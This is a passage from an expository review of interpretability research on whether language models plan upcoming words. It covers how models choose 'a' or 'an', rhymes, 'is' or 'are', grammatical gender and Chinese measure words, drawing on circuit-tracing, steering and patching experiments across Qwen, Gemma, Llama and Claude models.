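The first is transcoder error. An error term in a circuit can affect later features, but the graph doesn't show where the error came from. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the influence on the output could be traced back through features to the input tokens, rather than to error terms. On a sample prompt in an 18-layer research model, the traceable share was 61 percent with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers, and 37 percent with a separate transcoder for each layer, the type that Hanna and Ameisen use. The figure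 for their Qwen-3 circuits could be quite different, but a substantial part of the computation may still be missing. If no "accountant" feature appears on some prompt, the model may not have anticipated the word, or the transcoder may have no feature for it.

Because circuits treat attention patterns as fixed, they also can't show why the model attends to particular words. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". Their graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It omits that the model attended to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". In the accountant prompt, a circuit can show what attention brings to "is" from "financial records" or from the example about the biologist, but not why the model attended to those words.

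People also have to label the features and group them. Ameisen and colleagues call this grouping somewhat subjective, and they report mislabeling features even for simple addition, where they could later check the labels exactly. Labels can also make a group of features look more unified than it is. When the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature active on all twelve. A diagram's box labeled as promoting "an" may also contain different features for different prompts, so the accountant circuit and the circuit for "umbrella" may not share a last step. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic rule avoids hand labels for the planned-word features, but people still label the features that promote articles by hand.

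Even a well-labeled circuit describes the local replacement model, which may respond to changes differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in their graphs with the effect of ablating the first feature. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Predicted effects were reasonably accurate for the next few layers but much less accurate many layers later, so a long chain from "accountant" to "an" is harder to confirm than a short one.

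Only a small share of the total influence on the output passes through the planned-word features, even when the model correctly writes "an". Hanna and Ameisen don't find this surprising, because much of the influence probably comes from features that detect the need for an article and promote both "a" and "an". The method compares the logit of "an" with that of the average token, not with that of "a", so it counts these features in full. A circuit for the difference between the two articles' logits would cancel out much of this shared influence. The planned-word features would probably account for a larger share of that difference, which decides between "a" and "an".

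## How long before the article is the noun represented?

In their tests on articles, Kim and Lee intervened at the article position, as did Hanna and Ameisen, so their results don't show when the model worked out the noun. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the description is complete at "records". The model could form "accountant" there, and attention could then bring it to "is". Alternatively, attention could bring only the description to "is", where the model would form "accountant" just in time to choose the article.

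Maar and colleagues intervened earlier. They used questions, where a few tokens separate the end of the question from the article in the answer.

### Steering a question towards a different noun

The experiment uses ten pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", "elephant" and "whale", or "airport" and "hospital". The two nouns in a pair name the same kind of thing but take different articles. Steering in both directions, from "eye" to "heart" and from "heart" to "eye", gives 20 ordered pairs.

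Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the questions. Suggestive questions point clearly to one noun without naming it, and the researchers kept only those that at least two of three small models answered correctly. Each noun has 13 suggestive questions for building steering vectors and 5 for testing them. Each pair of nouns also has 7 neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" for "elephant" and "whale".

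The prompt starts with two solved examples, one answered with "a bicycle" and the other with "an airplane". Then come the question, a line break and "Answer:", so the article position is the colon. Maar and colleagues steered at one of three earlier tokens: the last word of the question, the question mark, or the newline after it. For layer ℓ and token *i*, the vector that steers from "eye" to "heart" is

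$$\mathbf{v}^{(\ell,i)}_{\text{eye}\to\text{heart}} = 1.5\left(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(\ell,i)}_{\text{heart}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(\ell,i)}_{\text{eye}}\right).$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average state at that layer and token over a noun's 13 training questions. The researchers add the vector to the residual stream while the model reads a new question about the eye. The factor of 1.5 compensates for errors in estimating the difference and gave more consistent effects than a factor of 1.

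The steering changes only one token, not the colon, so it can affect the article only through attention. If the question mark, the newline, "Answer" and the colon are separate tokens, the model predicts the article at the colon, four tokens after the last word of the question, and the noun is six tokens after that word.

The noun measure is the share of answers that contain the target noun, compared with how often the same model gives that noun when the question calls for it. The article measure is the share of answers that contain "a" and the share that contain "an".

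Steering can change the article and the noun by different amounts. Suppose a model answers "an eye" 90 times out of 100 without steering. When steered towards "heart", it answers "an eye" 50 times, "a heart" 30 times and "a nose" 20 times. The target noun appears in only 30 percent of answers, but "an" has dropped from 90 to 50 percent.

Both measures are slightly loose. The noun measure matches a string of letters, so "heart" would count as a success when the target is "ear". The article measure counts any "a" or "an" in the answer, including one that belongs to a different noun. These errors are probably small when answers are as short as those in the examples.

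### How often did the noun and the article change?

In all 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, steering made the target noun more frequent, and the articles shifted to match it. The models come from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and have between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

Steering a question about the heart towards "eye" made "an" more common and "a" less common, and steering the other way did the reverse. A vector that merely disrupted the model wouldn't explain both shifts. It might make the model use "a", the more common article, more often, but it wouldn't also make "an" more frequent when the target noun takes it.

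Steering worked better on neutral questions than on suggestive ones, where the target noun appeared far less often than when the question itself called for it. Maar and colleagues think information about the answer is spread over several tokens and layers, so changing one place leaves much of it intact. That seems plausible, since the model can still attend to all the original words of a suggestive question about the eye.

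The models also differed in where steering worked best:

- On suggestive questions, the best token was the last word of the question for every model except the instruction-tuned Qwen3 14B, where it was the question mark.
- On neutral questions, it was the last word for the Gemma models and the question mark for the Llama and Qwen models.
- On neutral questions, steering had a stronger effect in instruction-tuned models than in base models. On suggestive questions there was no clear pattern.

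Maar and colleagues report each model's results at the layer and token where steering worked best. Choosing the best of many locations tends to exaggerate an effect, especially on the measure used to choose. They compared locations using the target noun, so the noun figures are more likely to be exaggerated than the article figures. But the two are linked, because an answer that switches to "heart" will usually have "a" before it.

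### Does the question already contain the noun, or only the clues?

Maar and colleagues argue that if changing a token's state predictably changes the later answer, that token must represent the planned answer. Successful steering at the end of the question would then show that the model represents the answer there. This doesn't quite follow, because changing the clues can also change the answer predictably.

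Many of the 13 questions about the heart probably mention blood or beating, so the average difference between heart questions and eye questions would include that shared topic as well as the answer. Adding that difference to a question about the eye may be a bit like rewriting the question. The model could then work out "heart" at the colon, having represented only "the organ that pumps blood" before that.

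Neutral questions have the same problem. If the vector adds "lives in the sea" to "What large mammal is endangered?", the model will tend to answer "a whale", whether or not it represented "whale" before the colon.

The layers where steering works best are weak evidence that it changes more than the meaning of one word. When Maar and colleagues steered rhymes at the last word of a line, the lower layers usually worked best, which is expected if steering replaced the sound of that word. For questions, the middle layers worked best, and there the state at the last word can already combine information from the whole question. But they searched only the middle 80 percent of layers, and the combined information could still be a description rather than a noun.

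Closer analysis of Gemma 2 9B slightly favors the idea that the noun is represented early. An attention head in layer 39 of 42 seemed particularly important for answering questions, and the last MLPs contributed much of the rest. If that head brings the steered information to the colon, the model has only a few layers left to get from a description to a noun and then to an article. This would be easier if the noun were already represented. However, Maar and colleagues don't trace this path in enough detail to show what the head carries.

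Looking for planned-word features at the end of the question would be more informative. If zeroing a "heart" feature there, but not the features for blood or beating, made both "a" and "heart" less likely, this would be good evidence that the model had represented the noun before it reached the article.

The article could also be influencing the choice of noun. If steering changed only "an" to "a", the model could no longer write "eye" grammatically and might choose "heart" instead. To test this, one could write "a" into the prompt without steering and count how often "heart" follows. Maar and colleagues ran a similar check for "is" and "are" but don't report one for the articles. I expect the effect to be fairly small, since "a" alone gives no reason to prefer "heart" to any other noun that begins with a consonant.

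### The animal in the next sentence

An intervention is still much better evidence than a probe. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used probes to argue that a model's state at the end of a prompt encodes properties of the whole response, including which character will appear in a story. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story test and added a patching experiment. When they copied in the state from another prompt, the model produced that prompt's animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases.

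Their probe worked less well on the other models than on Llama-3 8B. Its F1 score was close to 0.6 for Qwen-3 8B and 32B and below 0.5 for the rest, typically with 600 or more examples per model. For comparison, random guessing among the four animals would score at most about 0.25.

The patch covered every layer, so it must have included whatever the probe had detected. Even so, it changed the animal to *any* other animal in fewer than 30 percent of cases. Llama-3 8B was easier to redirect than the other models.

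Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the models needed to plan. One continuation introduces "a small, curious fox", and many other animals could be small and curious. The article doesn't depend on the animal either, because the next word is "small". The model can choose the animal after it has written both adjectives.

Differences in the tasks and the interventions may explain why an early change had so little effect in the stories when steering worked in the questions. A question largely determines its answer, while the animal is a free choice that the model can make again at each token. Maar and colleagues added an exaggerated average difference at the location that worked best, whereas Hanna and Ameisen copied an ordinary state from a single prompt at a fixed token. So the contrast doesn't show that models plan their answers but not their animals, though it does mean that we can't use a successful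 probe to determine when a model settles on a noun.

In most text, models may represent little about the token several places ahead. As a control for their work on rhyme, Ma and Rui trained linear probes on ordinary text to predict the token *k* places later. Accuracy fell steadily as *k* increased, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. They trained on 1,000 passages, so a better probe could perhaps predict tokens further ahead. But nouns that a model can anticipate six tokens ahead are probably unusual, and the answer to an easy question is one of the more favorable cases.

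### Preparing for a rhyme

A rhyming couplet is another favorable case. The first line determines how the second should end, and in Ma and Rui's data, the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break.

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model began writing the second line, so it may not yet have chosen between them.

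Suppressing both features and adding one for "green" changed the final word only when the researchers did it at the newline. The "rabbit" features also affected earlier words by promoting features for comparisons, which promoted "like". Without the "rabbit" features, the model could write a line that led up to "habit" instead.

In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a "rabbit" or "green" feature made the line end in that word 70 percent of the time. The rest of the line often changed to fit the word, as in "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This is good evidence of forward and backward planning over a whole line. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, and outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because the model's weights aren't public.

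Hanna and Ameisen found much less preparation in Qwen-3. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, while they normally rhyme about 60 percent of the time. The early features therefore influence the rhyme, which is forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the second line and had the steered model fill it in. If the steered line had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered line than after the original one, but it produced the rhyme about equally often after both. Steering did change the words in the middle of the line, by more than random sampling would explain in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but these changes didn't make the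 new rhyme noticeably more likely. In the circuits, the model typically retrieves the rhyme from the first line only when the second line is nearly finished.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a similar test. They removed the first line as well as the last word and let the model complete what remained. All their models, including the Qwen3 ones, produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When a line had been steered toward a new rhyme, the models produced that rhyme at close to the normal rate.

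The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steered first line is still there, so the model can get the new rhyme directly from it without relying much on hints in the second line. In Maar and colleagues' test, the model has only the second line, which makes the test more sensitive to weak preparation. Qwen-3 may well prepare for a rhyme a little, without working back from it the way Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to.

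### Which token does the model rely on?

Many models encode the rhyme at the newline, but Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3-27B relies on that encoding. They measured how much better a probe did at the newline than at the first token of the second line. The advantage grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

Patching gave a different pattern. When they replaced the state in all layers at once, they redirected the rhyme in the following shares of completions:

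| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word works in the early layers and stops working around layer 30, just as patching the newline starts to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of the transfer from the rhyme word to the newline. Patching only what those heads carry redirected 57 percent of completions, compared with 63 percent for patching the newline's whole state at the best single layer.

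Maar and colleagues could also steer rhymes at the newline in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, so Gemma-3-27B is not the only model where this works. In most models, though, the token that matters is the rhyme word already in the input, such as "fright". A model can rely on that word without representing "night" in advance.

The same ambiguity affects the questions, where steering usually worked best at the last word. But a single word of the question doesn't reveal the answer in the way that "fright" reveals the rhyme, so successful steering at the end of the question is somewhat better evidence that the model has begun to work out what comes later.

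Results from small models are another reason to be careful about where a feature is added. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, found a single token in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B where adding a feature redirected the rhyme, and at first presented this as a replication of the planning site in Claude. According to a July 2026 correction, that token was the last in the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, and adding the feature at the newline had no effect. Adding a feature for "around" just before the next word is chosen mostly shows that the feature promotes "around".

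*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested the newline again in small models, using 8,640 generated lines. Steering there almost always determined the next token, but the effect disappeared before the rhyme at the end of the line. The paper describes whole-line planning as "not recovered" in these models rather than refuted, because Claude is far larger and the features available for small models may miss a plan.

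### How closely does an article resemble a line of verse?

With both articles and rhymes, changing the state at an earlier token can change a later word and some of the words leading up to it, with attention carrying the information forward. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that read from the end of the first line. Patching only these heads recovered 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect in four couplets. The same heads contributed little to question answering, so the model seems to use different components for rhyming and question answering.

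The model also represents different things early in questions and in couplets. The steering vectors for questions favor one noun over another, while those for couplets mostly favor a rhyme sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "light" and "night", which rhyme, they could change the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku is closer to the article case because it has features for the specific words "rabbit" and "habit".

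Articles and rhyming couplets differ most in how much the model has to do with the word it anticipates. An article requires adjusting only one token, and the noun can follow immediately, whereas a couplet requires choosing several words that make sense together and still allow the rhyme. Qwen-3 14B usually manages the article, with noun features that help it write "an", but shows little sign of choosing a couplet's words to fit the rhyme.

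In a small minority of Qwen-3 couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found a feature for a particular rhyme word that was active shortly before the model wrote it, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". Steering with features like this in ordinary prose sometimes made the larger models write the whole phrase, including the short words that lead up to the noun. Choosing "an" for "elephant" is more like this than like planning a line of verse, and a model can do it reliably even if it doesn't choose the last word of a line until it has almost reached it.

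## Do models anticipate in the same way for other words and languages?

Like "a" and "an", some other words depend on something later in the sentence. English speakers say "there is one dog" but "there are two dogs", Spanish articles depend on the gender of the noun, and Chinese speakers use a different word after the number when counting horses than when counting birds. In each case a language model has to write the dependent word first. Hanna and Ameisen ran versions of their article experiment on all three, and Kim and Lee repeated theirs on French and Italian articles.

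### "Is" or "are" before a number

Each prompt in this task describes a subtraction, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The right continuation is "is 1", so the model has to work out the number before it can choose the verb. Hanna and Ameisen used a program to generate 360 items from the numbers 1 to 9 and ten kinds of animal. These numbers allow 36 subtractions of a smaller number from a larger one, and 8 of them leave one animal. Pairing every subtraction with every animal would give exactly 360 items. If the items were made this way, about 22 percent need "is", close to the 23 percent that need "an" in the article task.

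Every model did well when the answer was "are". When it was "is", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters failed, the one with 4 billion scored just below chance, and those with 8 billion or more were always right.

The smaller models could do the arithmetic. When the researchers supplied the verb, every model gave the right number after the right verb. The smaller models also gave it after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were much less accurate after the wrong verb. Given "is", for example, they tended to write "1" even when more animals were left, which suggests that agreement influences their choice of number more than it does in the smaller models.

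This test can't show when a small model works out the number, because it could do the subtraction after reading the verb. But the circuits show that even models that did badly sometimes had a feature for the answer active before the verb, and that features for "1" activated others that promote "is". Features for 2 and 3 were less common, and features for larger numbers were even less common. Hanna and Ameisen don't know whether the models lack such features or the transcoders miss them.

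Setting the number features to zero made "is" less likely where it was correct, and multiplying them by five made it more likely. Neither change had much effect on "are", just as neither had much effect on "a" in the article task. This comparison is a little unfair because the models never failed on "are", so the boost had no errors to correct. When the researchers blocked all effects that pass through later features, the interventions had much less effect, but still more than in the article task. A feature for "1" may therefore promote "is" slightly by itself.

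This task is useful mainly because a stored phrase is a less likely explanation here than it is for "an accountant". In "is 1", one phrase ends and another begins, and "1" also follows "was", "has", "only" and many other words, so a model would gain little from storing this pair.

### Spanish and German gender

A Spanish article depends on the noun's grammatical gender, which a model has to learn largely noun by noun. Hanna and Ameisen had Claude 4 Sonnet write descriptions in the same format as the English ones, then filtered them by hand and rewrote some. The final set has 411 descriptions, 223 for nouns that take "el" and 188 for nouns that take "la". For example, a model should continue "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is") with "el pulpo" ("the octopus").

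The results were much weaker than in English. The models usually wrote "el" where it was correct, though none did so every time. Larger models were better at "la", but no model wrote it in more than 60 percent of the cases that needed it. The wording of the prompts may be partly responsible. A giraffe is "la jirafa", but a description of one would naturally begin with the masculine "El animal", which could make a model more likely to write "el".

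Hanna and Ameisen found few planned-word features, and many of those fired on the English word for the noun. This is surprising because English nouns have no gender. An "octopus" feature can lead to "el" only if the model connects it to the gender of "pulpo". The researchers intervened on features for either the Spanish or the English word, but setting them to zero or multiplying them by five had little effect.

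Hanna and Ameisen attribute this mainly to the shortage of features. An intervention can't do much if there is almost nothing to remove or multiply, so the result is not good evidence that models never plan a Spanish article. The larger models chose "la" often enough to suggest that they had some information about gender, but the experiment doesn't show where it came from. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is not very capable in languages other than English and Chinese.

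German is harder because the article depends on grammatical case as well as gender. "Der" goes with a masculine subject, as in "der Hund" (the dog), but also with a feminine indirect object, as in "der Frau" (to the woman). In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) asked whether models choose these articles by combining gender and case or by remembering which contexts go with which article.

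For each pair of gender and case combinations, Drechsel and colleagues learned a change to the model's weights that would replace one German article with another, such as "der" with "die" for masculine subjects. They trained each change to leave all other combinations alone, but the changes often affected those too, and the most affected weights overlapped substantially across combinations. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations. However, some of these weights may simply make the token "der" more likely. Changing them would affect every use of "der", even in a model that used a rule to decide when to write it.

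The researchers considered the words before a German article insufficient for choosing it, so they gave the left-to-right models an additional classifier that could also use the words after it. Their experiment therefore doesn't test anticipation, but the result suggests that a model could anticipate a German noun correctly and still have no single procedure for using the noun to choose its article.

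### Chinese measure words

Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Horses take *pǐ*, cattle take *tóu* and birds take *zhī*. Chinese has many more measure words than English has articles, and a general one, *gè*, can be used with many nouns.

Hanna and Ameisen wrote only ten items because their Chinese was limited. In one, someone hears singing from a cage, looks inside and sees "one ...", which should continue with the measure word *zhī* and the word for bird. They chose items on which the larger models gave the expected measure word, and some items allow more than one. The set therefore can't be used to measure how often models get measure words right, but it can still be used to study what happens inside the models.

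Features for the coming noun were active before the measure word, including "bird" features in the cage example and "painting" features in a sentence about an artist. The next step looked different from the one in English because features that promote measure words in general were common, but features that promote a particular one were often missing. *Tóu*, the measure word for cattle, did have its own feature.

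The researchers then ran a swap test, which they had not done for "a" and "an". They suppressed the features for the original noun, boosted those for another item's noun, and counted how often the model switched to that item's measure word. The success rate generally rose with model size, from 20 percent to 52.2 percent. Ten items give 90 ordered pairs, so 52.2 percent would correspond to 47 successful swaps.

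General disruption is an unlikely explanation because the new measure word has to match a different noun. A disrupted model might fall back on *gè*, but disruption alone would not explain a switch to the measure word for birds. On this point, the evidence is better than for the English article, although very few items were tested.

About half of the effect remained when the researchers allowed only direct effects on the output. They suggest this is because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. Cocktails take *bēi*, which means "cup", so a feature for cocktails could easily promote *bēi* directly. Beyond that, the model would need only a feature indicating that a measure word comes next. "Accountant" and "an" have no such connection. The other half must go through later features, including some that the transcoders may have missed.

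*From BERT to LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough indication of how often a model could anticipate the measure word in ordinary Chinese text. The researchers tested BERT, an older model that reads the words on both sides of a gap, on sentences from a corpus with 172 different measure words. BERT filled the gap correctly 62.3 percent of the time with the rest of the sentence visible, 33.2 percent with the noun hidden, and 25.6 percent with everything after the gap hidden.

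The last figure best matches the situation of a left-to-right model, and suggests that the earlier words often don't determine the measure word. The figure probably understates what a current model could do, because BERT has only about 110 million parameters and was trained to use the words on both sides of a gap.

Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models, from the Qwen3 family, by putting each candidate measure word into the complete sentence and comparing the average probabilities of the resulting sentences. Qwen3-8B chose correctly 39 percent of the time. They didn't use the probability of the measure word alone because, for a left-to-right model, the noun hasn't appeared yet at that point. This was sensible for their purpose, but a test of anticipation would need that probability, so their results don't show whether the Qwen3 models anticipate the noun.

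### French and Italian articles

French and Italian are closer to English because their articles also depend on how the next word begins. French uses "le" or "la" before a consonant, as in "le livre" (the book) and "la maison" (the house), but "l'" before a vowel, as in "l'école" (the school). Italian masculine nouns usually take "un", as in "un libro" (a book), but take "uno" before certain groups of sounds, as in "uno studente" (a student).

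Kim and Lee repeated their forecasting and steering experiments on one model for each language. They again kept only examples in which the model correctly predicted both the article and the word after it. The table compares the results with those for their largest English model.

| Language and model | Coming word among the five most probable tokens | Same measure for random words | Steering changed the article |
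|---|---|---|---|
| English, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 81.8% | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| French, Lucie-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| Italian, Minerva-7B-instruct | 91.4% | 36.9% | 66.3% |

The coming word was even easier to read from the model's layers in French and Italian than in the large English model, but steering changed the article less often. So even when the forecast is accurate, changing the sound it represents may not strongly affect the article. As in English, the forecast was already accurate in the middle layers, but steering became effective only in the last few. The steering direction may therefore represent the choice of article rather than the sound of the coming word, which is also possible in English.

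A general preference for the more common form seems to have little effect in Italian. Steering changed "un" to "uno" 67.2 percent of the time and "uno" to "un" 65.4 percent of the time, although "uno" is much rarer before nouns. In the large English model, by contrast, steering towards the common "a" worked noticeably better than towards "an".

Tokenization complicates the French result. Lucie uses two tokens for "l'" but only one for "le" or "la", so Kim and Lee lined up the examples by the state immediately before the noun. If the map for "l'" started one token before that, as it did in English, the model had already written the "l" and no longer had a free choice of article. The description of the method doesn't specify where the map started. If "un" and "uno" are single tokens in Minerva, the Italian test avoids this problem, and its result is easier to interpret.

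Both experiments leave out gender. Kim and Lee treated "le" and "la" as one category, and "un" and "uno" are both masculine. In ordinary French, a model has to anticipate the noun's first sound and, unless that sound requires "l'", its gender too. A representation of the noun itself could provide both properties, but one that contained only "starts with a consonant" would not let the model choose between "le" and "la". Testing both properties on the same sentences would therefore help show how much of the noun a model represents in advance.

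### Why Korean and Turkish don't test anticipation

Kim and Lee also studied Korean and Turkish, where the noun comes before the form that depends on it. The Korean particle that marks an object is *eul* after a consonant and *reul* after a vowel, as in *chaek-eul* (book) and *sagwa-reul* (apple). The Turkish ending for "at" or "in" matches the last vowel of the noun, so "at home" is *evde* but "at school" is *okulda*. The noun is already in the text when the model chooses the form, so the model doesn't need to predict the noun.

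Kim and Lee ran their invented-word test in these languages, using a separate direction for each. They found each direction from the forms that accompany the language's nouns in Wikipedia. Moving an invented noun along that direction shifted the model's choice from one form to the other in Korean, Turkish, French and Italian.

As in English, the invented noun is already in the prompt, so the test doesn't show anticipation in French or Italian either. It does show that models can use a property of a noun to choose the right form in several languages. Korean and Turkish are useful because they require this ability without requiring the model to predict the noun.

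The Korean choice depends on how a noun ends, the Turkish one on the type of its last vowel, and the French and Italian ones on how a word begins. Kim and Lee used a different model for each language, so their results can't show whether a single multilingual model handles all these choices in the same way.

### Preparing for a short phrase

Models can sometimes choose several words, not just an article, to lead up to a planned noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by steering models with the "night" features from the rhyming couplets and with similar features. The models were continuing short fragments of children's stories, where they had no particular reason to be planning for "night".

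One story normally continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "night" features boosted, it became "She saw a cat in the night". A "dream" feature led to phrases such as "a recurring dream" and "American dream". In these examples, the model wrote words that lead up to the noun as well as the noun itself.

To measure how often this happened, the researchers counted the steered texts that contained the target word, made sense up to that word, and included words that prepared for it and were absent from the unsteered version. A program checked for the target word. A Claude model judged whether the text made sense, and it agreed with the researchers on 80 of 100 test examples. Claude was unreliable at judging the preparation, so the researchers did that themselves on 100 texts per model.

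Larger models produced the target word more often and were more likely to prepare for it. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 percent of steered texts met all three conditions. Boosting some features seldom produced the target word, and boosting a feature too strongly spoiled the text.

The figure averages over several steering strengths, so using the best strength for each feature might give a better result. But "in the night" and "American dream" are common phrases, so the objection that a model has stored the whole phrase is much stronger here than for "is 1". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features may work by promoting short word sequences that end in the target word, though they call their uncertainty "rather high".

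### One mechanism or a recurring pattern?

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models don't use the same circuit for every case. In their view, models acquire "piecemeal planning abilities" that share a pattern, in which features for the coming word activate other features that promote a suitable earlier word. Whether a model learns to do this in a given case depends on the model's size, the difficulty of the case, and how much getting it right reduces the training loss.

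The uneven results suggest that models use different mechanisms to choose "an" and "is", since a shared mechanism should make the two abilities rise and fall together more than they do. Qwen-3 8B always chooses "is" correctly but still often misses "an". Base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, are slightly better than instruction-tuned ones at "an" but never become good at "is". Hanna and Ameisen think this is because the article task resembles ordinary text, while instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

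A shared mechanism could still produce uneven scores by failing where the features it needs are weak or missing, as they are in Spanish. The circuits are more direct evidence against a shared mechanism, because their later steps differ. The models have features that promote "an" or "is" specifically, but for many Chinese measure words they seem to have only a general feature, which works together with the meaning of the noun.

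A broader study of grammar, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026), found some overlap between different kinds of agreement. For each of 67 English constructions, it compared grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in seven models and selected the 1 percent of entries in the residual stream that differed most between the two. Two random selections of this size would share about 1 percent of their entries. The selections for different types of English agreement, such as "this dog" against "these dogs" and "the dog runs" against "the dogs run", shared 15 to 23 percent, while selections for agreement shared 6 to 8 percent with those for other constructions.

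The overlap was much smaller between languages that differ more. In Gemma 3 4B, English agreement overlapped about 10 percent with Russian agreement and only 2.2 percent with Chinese agreement. Chinese measure words overlapped 0.5 percent with other Chinese agreement, less than expected by chance. So agreement doesn't seem to be a single category in that model, even within Chinese.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured the model at the end of each sentence, after it had read both words that have to agree. The shared entries may help the model detect whether two words match, but the study can't show whether it also uses them to choose the first word in anticipation of the second.

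Models plausibly share the representation of the coming word but learn each use of it separately, which would explain the recurring pattern. An "accountant" feature also fires in texts that already mention accountants, so it would be useful even to a model that never planned an article, and the English features in the Spanish prompts suggest that some of these features work across languages. The model would still have to learn separately that "an" depends on a noun's first sound, "la" on its gender, and *pǐ* on the kind of thing it names. A direct test would be to boost the same "apple" feature in English and Spanish prompts in one multilingual model. If the feature is shared but the connections are separate, boosting it should promote "an" in English, but "la" (as in "la manzana") in Spanish only if the model has also learned that connection.

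## How common is this anticipation, and in which models?

Published estimates of how large a model must be before it anticipates the word after an article vary, mostly because researchers used different tasks, examples and definitions of success. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models reliably got "an" right only with at least 14 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues report implicit planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters and call it "a universal mechanism". Kim and Lee could read the coming word before the article in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

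### Different tasks and different pass marks

| Task | Smallest models with a positive result | Choice of examples | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a description, such as "Someone who handles financial records is" | 14 billion for reliable success, 4 billion for partial success | Descriptions that people checked for clarity | "An" is the most probable next token |
| Answer a short question while researchers steer towards another noun | 1 billion | Questions that small models could answer | The articles shift to fit the new noun |
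| Continue a Wikipedia sentence | 1 billion | Places where the model's top guesses were right | The coming word is among five decoded tokens, and steering changes the article |

Hanna and Ameisen measure recall, which for "an" is the share of prompts needing "an" on which the model ranks it first. Recall misses any increase in the probability of "an" that still leaves it below first place. Suppose three models give "an" probabilities of 2, 40 and 55 percent on the accountant prompt, with the rest on "a". Only the third model's answer counts toward recall. Yet the logit difference between the articles rises by about 3.5 from the first model to the second, and by only 0.6 from the second to the third. The second model may well have anticipated "accountant", but not strongly enough to outweigh its bias toward "a".

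Maar and colleagues compare each model with and without steering, so a model that usually writes the wrong article can still pass their test if steering shifts its choice of article in the right direction. They also say that planning is weaker in smaller models, which they describe as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's results, so the two groups disagree less than their main claims suggest.

Maar and colleagues also used easier questions. They started with 100 nouns and 30 questions about each, and kept only nouns with 18 or more questions that at least two of their three test models answered correctly. That left 20 common nouns. Hanna and Ameisen used 458 nouns, and some of their descriptions fit more than one noun. For example, "handles financial records" fits both "accountant" and "bookkeeper".

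The solved examples in the prompts may matter too. Maar and colleagues show the model one answer with "a" and then one with "an", while Hanna and Ameisen's single example usually has "a", which a small model may copy. Maar and colleagues' examples may make "an" likely enough for a small model's shift under steering to be detectable. They can't explain the effect of steering itself, because they are the same with and without it.

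Kim and Lee's data suggest that small models do write "an" in favorable contexts. For each model, including Gemma-3-1b-it with only 1 billion parameters, they collected 50,000 places in Wikipedia where the model correctly ranked "an" first and then correctly predicted the next word. The Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never ranked "an" first on Hanna and Ameisen's descriptions. The models come from different families, but the difference in text probably matters more. Wikipedia is enormous and full of familiar phrases such as "is an American", which a small model can complete without working out an unusual noun from a description.

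These differences could explain most of the conflict. Model family alone can't explain it, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models. It is unclear whether the smallest Qwen3 models anticipate the noun weakly in the description task or not at all. One could check by comparing their logit differences on prompts for "accountant" and "biologist". If "an" were consistently more probable on the "accountant" prompts, the models would have some information about the coming word that recall doesn't detect.

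### Qwen-3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

The table gives Hanna and Ameisen's results for the instruction-tuned models. The last two columns show how many planned-word features were active on prompts that need "an".

| Parameters | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" | Features when the model was right | Features when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Above 80% | Zero | No right answers | Very few |
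| 4 and 8 billion | Above 80% | In between, rising with size | Many | Notably fewer |
| 14 billion | Above 80% | Above 80% | Many | Many, but slightly fewer |

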